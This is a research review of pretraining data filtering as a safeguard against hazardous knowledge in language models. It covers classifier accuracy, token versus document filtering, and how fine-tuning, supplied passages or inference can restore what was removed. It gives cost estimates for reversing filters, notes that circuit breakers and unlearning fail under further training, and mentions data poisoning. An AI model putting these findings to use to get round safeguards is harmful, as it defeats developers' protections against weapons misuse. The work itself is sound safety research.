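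The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's larger models. The model wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version of it without refusal training wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score on these documents, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. The prompted classifier may have had an advantage because it was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was judging text from its own family of models.

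Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step. Although the prompted classifier had scored best, the model trained on data checked by both classifiers did slightly better on the CBRN questions than it would have without filtering.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The synthetic test documents may have differed from real pretraining documents, which would make a high F1 score on the test weak evidence of performance on the corpus. An answer to an exam question is usually short and on topic, whereas a web page may contain one relevant paragraph among unrelated material. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a written prompt, and that the fine-tuned classifier learned distinctions from its labelled examples that the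 prompt's rules did not express.

Neither suggestion fully explains an increase, because a useless second step should leave the model about as capable as an unfiltered one. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool to keep the dataset the same size. Those replacements may have helped the model a little, or the increase may be due to chance. Either way, the ranking of the classifiers on the test did not match the ranking of the models trained on the data they filtered.

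Adding the named-entity list made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the same documents. The researchers therefore used the classifier alone. They also read samples of the text it flagged, which matched the information they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of good precision, but it doesn't measure how many documents the classifier missed.

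### Scoring single words

Both filters keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead score each token, a word or piece of a word. They used medical text as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

Their data show that filtering whole documents is imprecise. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter either leaves many short medical passages in place or discards much other text to remove them. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

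A token filter can either keep medical words in the model's input without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder. Keeping the words leaves sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from them as context. Replacing them prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Scoring single tokens makes ambiguity a bigger problem. "Virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. Most language models process text from left to right, so in a sentence that begins "The virus had spread to every", such a model would have to classify "virus" before reaching "laptop" or "hospital ward". Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small models, one running forwards through the text and the other backwards. They then fitted a simple classifier to the models' combined internal activity, so that it could use the words on both sides of a token.

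### Labels for millions of tokens

Nobody had a large set of text with every medical word marked, so the researchers generated labels from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. The labelling had four steps:

1. One Claude model wrote a short description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had about 600.
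2. They marked a token as medical if it activated at least two of those features unusually strongly, meaning four standard deviations above the average.
3. They also marked a neighbouring token if it activated at least one medical feature at all.
4. They repeated the third step until no more tokens qualified.

The last two steps are meant to capture whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" is distinctively medical, but the instruction is the whole phrase. The researchers chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and they describe the labels as systematically noisy.

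The classifier was trained on 8.2 million of these tokens, half of them medical. Its F1 score was 0.856 on held-out text of the same mixture and 0.894 on web documents alone. An off-the-shelf ModernBERT scored 0.794 and 0.812. Both models read text in both directions, so the difference in their scores does not measure how much that helps. Some of the difference came from training on more medical text and using larger models.

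The document classifier scored higher, at 0.922 and 0.941, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable because it had the easier task of labelling whole pages and learned from labels that Claude had assigned to whole pages. A document classifier can label nearly every page correctly and still remove pages on which half the text is harmless. In models trained on the filtered data, token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering did, and it reduced ability in biology less.

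The researchers compared token classifiers of a single design, each set to remove exactly 20% of tokens. Those with higher F1 scores better separated medical ability from the model's other abilities.

### What noisy labels do to the result

To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford deliberately spoiled their best classifier's output by flipping a random share of its decisions. If the classifier is right with probability a, and each decision flips with probability r, the resulting error rate is:

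error = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

The classifier agreed with the labels 89% of the time, an error rate of 11%. Flipping one in ten of its decisions at random would raise the error rate to about 19%, because 8.9% of all decisions would change from correct to wrong and 9.9% would stay wrong.

Filtering became much less effective. The first few extra errors did the most damage, and further errors mattered less once the classifier was already poor. This is consistent with the concern that a capable model can learn from a few examples that the filter misses. However, random flips are artificial because they let through a little of every medical subject, while a real classifier's mistakes may cluster, as the declassification reviewers' mistakes did.

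The researchers found that lowering the threshold to remove far more text is a partial remedy. A poor classifier used this way still removes a larger share of the medical text than of everything else, and a sufficiently large model can learn the other subjects from what is left. However, the model performs worse in general. The remedy also relies on large models learning well from little text, which could equally help them learn from the hazardous text that remains. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

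Coarse labels did less harm than random labeling errors. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. In another test, a larger token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels became more accurate than the weaker one, but document classifiers did not outperform the classifiers that labeled their training data.

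### Why a good score can mean poor precision

An F1 score of 0.96 sounds close to perfect, but hazardous documents are presumably much rarer in a training corpus than in the test. Precision on any collection of documents follows from three quantities:

precision = (h × recall) / (h × recall + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of documents that are hazardous, and f is the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags.

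A hypothetical corpus of one billion documents contains 100,000 hazardous ones, or one in 10,000. A filter with 95% recall that flags 1% of harmless documents would remove 95,000 of the hazardous documents and miss 5,000. It would also remove about 10 million harmless ones, so its precision would be about 0.9% and its F1 score about 0.02.

On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, the same filter would have 99% precision and an F1 score of 0.97. To reach 50% precision on the invented corpus without losing recall, it would have to flag no more than about one harmless document in 10,500.

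A real audit found precision almost as low. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran an existing classifier over a very large pretraining corpus. It grades text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) for harmful content in general, not only weapons. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade 975 of the documents that had scored 5. Claude rated only 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, search-engine spam, source code, and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely.

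The researchers treated any score of 3 or more as harmful. Claude gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier scored 3, which put them below the cut-off. Claude is not a panel of experts and may have been too lenient, but it would have to be very lenient to explain a gap this large. Minder and colleagues point out that they audited only flagged documents, so they could establish that precision was low but could not tell how many harmful documents the classifier had missed.

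### What moving the threshold trades

The next table extends the invented example, with made-up but plausible figures for a higher and a lower threshold:

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless documents flagged | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20,000 | 1 million | 7.4% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 5,000 | 10 million | 0.9% |
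| Low | 99% | 5% | 1,000 | 50 million | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15,000 more hazardous documents and removes 9 million more harmless ones, or 600 for each hazardous one. Lowering it again catches only 4,000 more and removes about 10,000 harmless documents for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmless documents are. Losing fifty million pages of spam would not matter, but the harmless documents most likely to score highly are about neighbouring science.

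O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 in their weak version, which removes any document the classifier rates as at least 1.05% likely to be hazardous. They raised it to 0.5 in the extra-weak version. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939, which cut the filtered model's lead over random guessing on WMDP by a third without significantly lowering its scores on the harmless tests. A classifier's score depends on the examples it learned from and may not match the true probability, so these thresholds don't show how much stricter one team's filter was than another's.

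Some researchers choose the share of text to remove and let that determine the threshold. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until they had discarded 20% of the corpus by length. Fixing the share makes experiments easier to compare, but the filter then removes a fifth of the corpus whether or not a fifth of it is about medicine.

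Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover poor filtering only at the end of a long training run, and correcting it may mean retraining the model from scratch.

### Three sources of error

A filter's mistakes have different causes, and more context would help with only some of them.

Some labels are wrong, or at least disputable. Human reviewers disagree about sensitive documents, and a model's labels reflect its instructions. Llama's prompt instructed it to lean towards removing technical text about COVID-19, so the classifier trained on its labels learned that preference as if it were a property of the text. More context, such as a document's source or the surrounding pages, can help when a labeller lacks information, but it won't settle disagreements about how cautious to be or which reader to imagine.

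In other cases the target is clear and the classifier still gets it wrong, as with the basketball tournament article. Context within the document can prevent some of these errors. It lets a classifier distinguish a computer virus from a biological one, and a classifier that processes a long report in pieces might do better if it could process the whole report at once. But more context would not have helped with the tournament article, which was short enough to fit in the classifier's input and was mostly about seeding and schedules. A higher threshold might have helped, or more training examples of ordinary writing that mentions the pandemic.

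The remaining errors arise because the filters select text by topic, which is only a proxy for the developer's concern, what the trained model will be able to do. A virology paper may be on topic but add nothing to a model's ability to cause harm, perhaps because many other pages repeat its contents. Another text may add a good deal without looking relevant. The document alone can't show how much it contributes, because that depends on the rest of the corpus and on what the model has already learned.

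F1 scores mainly detect the second kind of error, wrong decisions. They compare the classifier's decisions with the labels, so a classifier that reproduced every mistaken label would score a perfect 1. A classifier that reproduced correct topic labels would also score 1, even if the topic were a poor guide to the danger.

### From topic to contribution

Rathi and Radford train their classifier to find medical knowledge, hoping this approximates the text that gives a model medical ability. They expect errors in both directions, and note that the classifier may miss some influential text because its influence is hard to trace. The boundaries of the topic are also debatable. Their definition of medicine includes virology and immunology but leaves out epidemiology, psychiatry and childcare, largely because it follows the subjects in the medical exams they used for testing.

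OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, on English documents, a few of which contained scraps of French, such as a quoted phrase in the middle of an English sentence. The model picked up some basic French from them. A filter that sorted documents by language would have correctly labelled nearly all of those pages as English, so the model would still have learned from them. Token filtering would catch the scraps because they are recognisably French, but it would miss text that teaches a skill without showing any sign of the subject.

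In their experiments, the topic was a good enough stand-in, because filtering medical words greatly reduced medical ability. Medicine may be an unusually favourable case, because it has its own vocabulary and the researchers wanted to remove nearly all medical knowledge. Someone worried about weapons wants to remove only a small part of biology or chemistry, and that part shares most of its words with the rest.

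The more direct approach is to estimate how much each piece of text contributes. One way is to use influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's behaviour would change if a given example had counted for more or less in training. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering on such estimates, as do Chen and colleagues, but neither team has tried it. Earlier work with influence functions found that influence varies a lot between words in the same document, which was one reason for scoring tokens.

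Glarou and Jaggi argue that even scoring tokens or measuring influence only predicts which data will teach the unwanted subject, and that any such prediction "remain[s] a proxy" for what the model will eventually learn from the remaining data. They keep the filter and add a step during training that counteracts the unwanted knowledge, using some of the documents that the filter ranked highest. Because that step corrects the model directly, it depends less on the filter having found every relevant document. It still needs a classifier to choose the documents, so developers must still decide which topic to look for.

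## What filtered language models know and can be taught

To find out what a model knows after training on filtered data, researchers compare it with a matching model trained on unfiltered data, because the filter's F1 score doesn't measure this. Some also train the filtered model further on the missing subject to see how quickly it matches the unfiltered one.

### A third, or three percentage points

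Chen and colleagues trained such pairs from scratch. With the filter they settled on, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the accuracy above the 25% that guessing would yield:

share of the lead kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model scored 2.9 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model, losing a third of that model's lead over guessing.

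Subtracting the guessing rate makes sense, since a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the answers right. But dividing by a lead over guessing of only 8.7 points makes the percentage unstable. Both accuracies have a stated margin of error of 0.4 points, so if the two errors ran in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

Even the unfiltered model knew little of this material. Assuming each model either knew an answer or guessed at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. The experiment is good evidence that the filter had some effect, but poor evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows most of the answers. Scores on harmless tests of general knowledge, natural science, prose and code did not fall significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear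 pattern. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training or clever prompts could restore what the filter had removed.

### Why the format of the test matters

O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect in larger models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from the annealing data. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice so that every model trained on the same total amount.

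The researchers first had to deal with guessable questions in WMDP. Someone who picks the longest answer to every biology question will get 46% right. Three other language models, shown only the answer choices, each scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868.

They also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, in which the model sees the question without any options. The researchers calculate how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. Guessing still yields 25%, but the model can't compare the options or rule out the odd ones.

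| Training data | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Fill-in (1,076 questions) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance in the fill-in format, but 9 or 10 points better than chance in multiple choice. They may have kept fragments of knowledge that let them recognise an answer they couldn't have produced. They may also have used cues in the options, because dropping the questions that three models all guessed would not remove every cue. The filtered models could use such cues, since they scored 49% and 57% on the 405 easily guessed questions.

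Another possible explanation was that the filter had removed so many exam-like documents that the models had too little training on the exam format. The researchers tested this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so a lack of training on the format doesn't explain the gap.

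Filtering did little or no harm to scores on the general tests. The weakly filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one, but this is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Most of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after the unrelated multiple-choice training.

The unfiltered model itself answered only 53% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open-weight model of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training it once it reached about 50%, to save computing power for the filtering experiments.

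### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Small models often score near chance on exams even without filtering, so exam scores can't show what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford therefore relied mainly on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They converted loss into "effective compute", the amount of computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, because a difference of 0.3 in loss means little to most people.

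They trained unfiltered models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and plotted each one's loss on medical text against the computation used to train it. For each filtered model, they then read off the computation at which an unfiltered model would have had the same medical loss:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

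For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token filtering and around 30-fold with document filtering. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on data with medical words removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation.

Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text along with model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the token-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters, and the document-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

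The 7,000-fold figure is less exact than it looks. An unfiltered model with 20 million parameters would be smaller than any the researchers trained, so they apparently extrapolated beyond their data. Comparing models by loss also favours token filtering, which never trains the model to predict medical words. The model will therefore predict those words badly even if it has picked up some understanding of them from context. The figure does not measure how slowly the model runs or how much computation it would take to restore its medical knowledge.

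Rathi and Radford recognised that problem and tested their largest models in other ways. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in subjects unrelated to medicine did not noticeably change. They also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. It rated the token-filtered models' answers no more than about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers, as it had on loss.

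### Why filtering affects larger models more

Both kinds of filtering had more effect as the models grew. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They kept text on virology and removed papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code.

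They used a related measure, the "compute ratio", which compares a filtered model with earlier stages of a single unfiltered training run. A ratio of 0.25 means the filtered model predicts the removed subject as well as the unfiltered model did a quarter of the way through training. A ratio of 1 means filtering had no effect. Since Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with a series of smaller finished models, the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable.

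Roland and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the trend. A small model gets better at any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from text on other subjects. As models grow, more of the unfiltered model's improvement comes from facts about the subject, which the filtered model cannot get elsewhere.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can therefore widen without the filtered model getting worse. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. The widening gap should be less reassuring to a developer who cares about what the filtered model can do than to one who cares how far it lags behind an unfiltered model.

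The benefit also depends on catching most of the relevant text. In another experiment with 800-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, so the filter let through the relevant documents in the other half. The filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, meaning they learned them about as well as the unfiltered model had 85% of the way through its training.

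Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, worry that missed documents could become a bigger problem at larger scale. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, whereas a filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous documents will leave more of them in a larger corpus. But poisoned documents are written to affect the model, so the finding may not apply to ordinary scientific papers that a filter missed.

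### How much further training restores the subject

O'Brien and colleagues further trained their finished models on scientific papers about topics close to dangerous biology, using up to about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards the researchers had added after pretraining. Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on.

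Filtering also held up when the researchers trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, which did not change their WMDP scores. The same training soon made "circuit breaking" fail. This method modifies a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes an unwanted subject. The difference matters because most people who fine-tune an open-weight model have no interest in weapons, and they could disable a fragile safeguard by accident.

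Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from English Wikipedia before training a model with 254 million parameters. The model then had to train on 85 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. When they also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, it needed 92 million, a small gain for losing three more subjects. After "unlearning", a set of techniques for erasing knowledge from a finished model, recovery took only 13 million tokens.

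Rathi and Radford compared filtering with the same unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up on medical text, and the model trained with medical words removed needed 13 times as many. These differences are far smaller than the 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns, probably because a filtered model still knows English, biology and the conventions of scientific writing, and has to learn only the missing medical knowledge.

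Glarou and Jaggi found much less resistance. Their largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to match an unfiltered one on medical papers.

| Experiment | Largest model tested | Subject removed | Test of recovery | Further training needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to weapons work | WMDP questions | Up to about 300 million tokens |
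| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Predicting Wikipedia articles on biology | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |

The 3,000-fold spread probably comes partly from differences in the tests. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on medical papers and measured how well the models predicted other medical papers. A model can improve at this by learning the papers' style and vocabulary, and the unfiltered model it had to match had no such training. Answering exam questions requires more specific facts. The models, filters and training texts also differed, so no single number describes how durable filtering is.

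### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering only withholds text, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the annealing data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They found no convincing benefit, and the filtered models' WMDP scores often rose. They suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, which helped them exploit cues in the questions.

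In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi had more success by adding suppression steps to training on filtered text. After every 50 ordinary steps, one extra step adjusts the parameters to make the model worse at predicting documents from the most medical 5% of the corpus. The researchers think the continued ordinary training may preserve useful abilities that the extra steps would otherwise damage.

They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, the number of tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered one on medical papers was:

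- 0.10 million after document filtering
- 0.15 million after document filtering and then unlearning
- 0.23 million after token filtering
- 2.09 million after document filtering with suppression

Suppression multiplied the training needed by about 20 at this size and by only 3 at the smallest. The model's predictions of general text barely changed, but it was somewhat worse at biology questions than a model with filtering alone. Results across sizes are not fully comparable because the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model to protect its general performance.

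Even after a twentyfold increase, the resistance is still small. The 2.09 million tokens amount to roughly 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on, and every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed. The result is a promising sign that developers can add resistance during pretraining, but nobody has tested whether suppression would also multiply the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured with exam questions.

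### Whether data or computing is the obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers argue that good training data will be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and actually hazardous material may take much more expertise to assemble than a harmless substitute.

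In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing costs. They calculated from the running times that O'Brien and colleagues reported that one training run would take about 10 hours on a high-end AI chip and cost around $50. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000 for pretraining all their models.

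The estimates are compatible because they cover different costs. Maiwald and colleagues assume a suitable dataset is already available, though they acknowledge this may not be true and add that some people would lack the skill to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues assume computing is cheap and expect the data to be expensive. But their $200,000 comparison probably overstates the cost of data, since the sum also paid for test questions and material on other subjects. They suggest that a comparable collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

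One experiment supports the idea that the choice of data matters. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on 80,000 of the highest-scoring documents that their filter had removed. This raised WMDP scores less than training on the same amount of text from papers that experts had selected. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the WMDP questions came from those papers, so training on them partly prepared the models for the test.

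How much protection a filter gives against a determined person depends on the subject. If the missing knowledge is in a well-organised public literature, restoring it mainly takes some technical skill and a little money for computing. If the knowledge is scattered, unpublished or hard to recognise without training, finding it could be a serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and the harm it could enable is not well understood. Someone who can download an equally capable unfiltered model also has no need to undo the filter.

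### What a prompt or a search can supply

A model can use information it never learned if someone provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of papers close to dangerous biology. The filtered models did poorly without the summaries, but both they and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A search tool could have a similar effect by finding the relevant passage for the model.

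The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, but not that it could combine many specialist papers into a working plan. Rathi and Radford saw a hint of this difference when their filtered models repeated medical words from a question but almost always used them incorrectly. Those models were much smaller and knew almost no medicine, so a modern model with a narrower gap in its knowledge would probably make better use of what it read.

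Letting a model search the web weakens a filter most where the removed information is easy to find online. A company that hosts its own model can screen the search results, but it loses that control when it releases the weights.

When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model could no longer reliably answer the biology questions, even when the supplied text contained the answer. The two methods partly offset each other's weaknesses, since filtering withstands further training better and circuit breaking interferes with the use of supplied text. But when the researchers combined further training with supplied passages, every defence they tested failed.

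A few examples in a prompt can also teach a model a way of behaving. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training than the unfiltered one, and examples of harmful answers more easily led it to behave badly. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which take no special knowledge. This would explain why filtering was more reliable at keeping a model from learning virology than at preventing bad behaviour.

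### What the proxy tests leave unknown

All of these experiments measured loss or answers to fairly short questions. Using knowledge in practice involves many steps, including noticing that something has gone wrong and deciding what to change. O'Brien and colleagues point out that harmful use of biology may also require a model to interpret images and operate other software, which WMDP does not test. Their models handled only text and were not trained as assistants, so nobody could have run a realistic trial with them.

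A low score could also be misleading, because a model that lacks the facts might still be useful to someone who can look them up and mainly needs help with reasoning or troubleshooting.

Average loss has a different weakness, because a few very bad predictions could raise it even if the model kept most of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues found no sign of this with a different method, which confines knowledge of a subject to certain parameters and then switches those parameters off. Their finding does not cover filtered models.

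The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest in the studies of scale had 5 billion. Leading models are far larger and go through extensive later training. Roland and colleagues have not verified that their trends continue at that scale or hold in a production setting. They also ran only one experiment at each of their two largest sizes, so the upper end of the trend is based on very few models.

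Most of the removed subjects were also much broader than real weapons knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi discarded a fifth of their corpus to remove medicine. Biology made up about 4% of the text that Shilov and colleagues used, which they consider probably higher than the real share of hazardous material. Rarity could make filtering easier, since even an unfiltered model might learn little from a handful of documents. It could also make each missed document matter more, because a few would be a large share of the hazardous material. An experiment with real hazardous text could help settle this, but it would require the secrecy that researchers use proxies to avoid.

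## What a model can infer from the text that remains

Even a perfect filter for a subject would leave related documents, and a model may be able to infer some of the missing material from them. Designers of secure databases studied a similar problem decades ago, because people could deduce restricted records from the ones they were allowed to see.

### Aggregation and inference in databases

*NCSC Technical Report*, by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, reviewed this research for the US National Computer Security Center in the 1990s. It distinguishes aggregation from inference. Aggregation, as defined in Lunt's *Aggregation and Inference* (1989), occurs when officials classify a collection more highly than any item in it. Inference occurs when someone deduces restricted information from items they are permitted to see.

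The standard example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Inference may need only one entry. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the National Security Agency's Cryptologic Quarterly, describes a database that gives a cover story, "Language", as an organisation's specialty but also gives the organisation's real phone number. A user without clearance could use the number to identify likely employees and their specialties, and from those work out what the organisation really does.

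Ashby and colleagues point out that nobody can design a sensible rule for the directory without knowing what the rule is meant to protect, which might be the agency's total staff, the strength of one department or the identity of a few special employees.

Labels can control some kinds of aggregation. If names and salaries are harmless apart but sensitive together, a database can store the link between them under a higher classification. Researchers were still looking for effective controls for collections of similar items, such as directory entries. Some considered rules for such collections unsound in principle, much as Arvin Quist did in writing about classifying compilations.

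Inference is harder to prevent because it doesn't require breaking a security mechanism. The designer has to anticipate everything a reader might use, including common sense and specialist knowledge that the database does not contain. Many researchers simplified the task with a "closed-world assumption" that readers reason only from what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues warn that a real adversary would also use outside information. A reader may prove the hidden information strictly, prove it with one extra assumption, or only show that it is more likely than the designer considers acceptable.

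Database defences have one advantage over filters, which is that they can respond to each query. Those in the review include altering answers, restricting queries and keeping records for audit. A company that hosts a language model can do similar things, but a pretraining filter is applied before anyone asks a question.

### Facts that no training document states

A language model can combine facts during training, when there is no query to inspect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces research on this to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they later prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German.

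The training data in that experiment stated the fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that no document stated. Their concern was filtering, since scattered hints may remain after a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five harmless tasks in which each example gave only a small clue. They then asked the model directly about the hidden information, without showing it the examples again or letting it reason in writing.

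| Task | Training examples | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between an unnamed city and known ones | Which city it is | Named it correctly 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between 70% and 80% heads in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The formula for each function | Defined most of the simple ones, struggled with more complex ones |
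| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions with no names | Which two functions they are | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct value 80% probability, on average |

In the locations task, the hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which appeared only under labels such as "City 50337". The model was trained on about 5,000 examples for each. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model could not answer by naming a close neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. Guessing among the five cities would have been right 20% of the time.

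The 56% is impressive, but all five cities are very well known. A model that had learned only a city's rough location might still name the right one, and the tested model's distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average. But it also chose correctly from lists that included other cities in the same country, so it had learned more than the general region.

The training examples held only distances and directions, so a developer who searched them for the word "Paris" would have found nothing. The model supplied the geography from its earlier training, which is the kind of outside knowledge that the closed-world assumption leaves out.

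The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them. GPT-3.5 did worse this way on every task and essentially failed on three. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden facts during training, not while answering.

Treutlein and colleagues were cautious about what this meant for safety. Results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the questions, and the researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex reasoning a dangerous subject would require. Every example in their training sets also bore on the same few hidden facts, whereas a real corpus mixes the clues with irrelevant documents. That should make inference harder, although the variety of a real corpus might help.

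GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. Later research suggests that the effect extends beyond these five tasks. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* cites a 2025 finding that models trained to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models learn more from sources that are supported by other training examples than from sources that are contradicted by them. To do that, a model must somehow relate separate documents to one another. Neither finding comes from models trained on a filtered corpus.

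### Deriving removed knowledge from retained knowledge

A model may also infer missing knowledge when someone uses it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that removing a conclusion achieves little if a capable model keeps the premises. They illustrate this with a simplified world in which an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

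Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers from the training data. The words "big" and "striped" remain, because the model needs them to recognise zebras. A user can therefore describe a big striped cat in the prompt, under any name, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

They write about unlearning, but they assume that it works perfectly and leaves the model as if it had never trained on tigers, so their argument applies equally to a perfect filter. They conclude that developers must also screen what users ask and what the model answers, though they expect such screening to be limited too.

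The argument isn't backed by an experiment, and its strength depends on the subject. It is strong where the missing knowledge follows from a short definition, but weak where someone had to discover that knowledge by observation. For example, a model can't work out how many tigers live in a particular forest by reasoning about stripes. The user in the example also has to know what a tiger is before describing one, so the model regains the concept only because the user supplies it.

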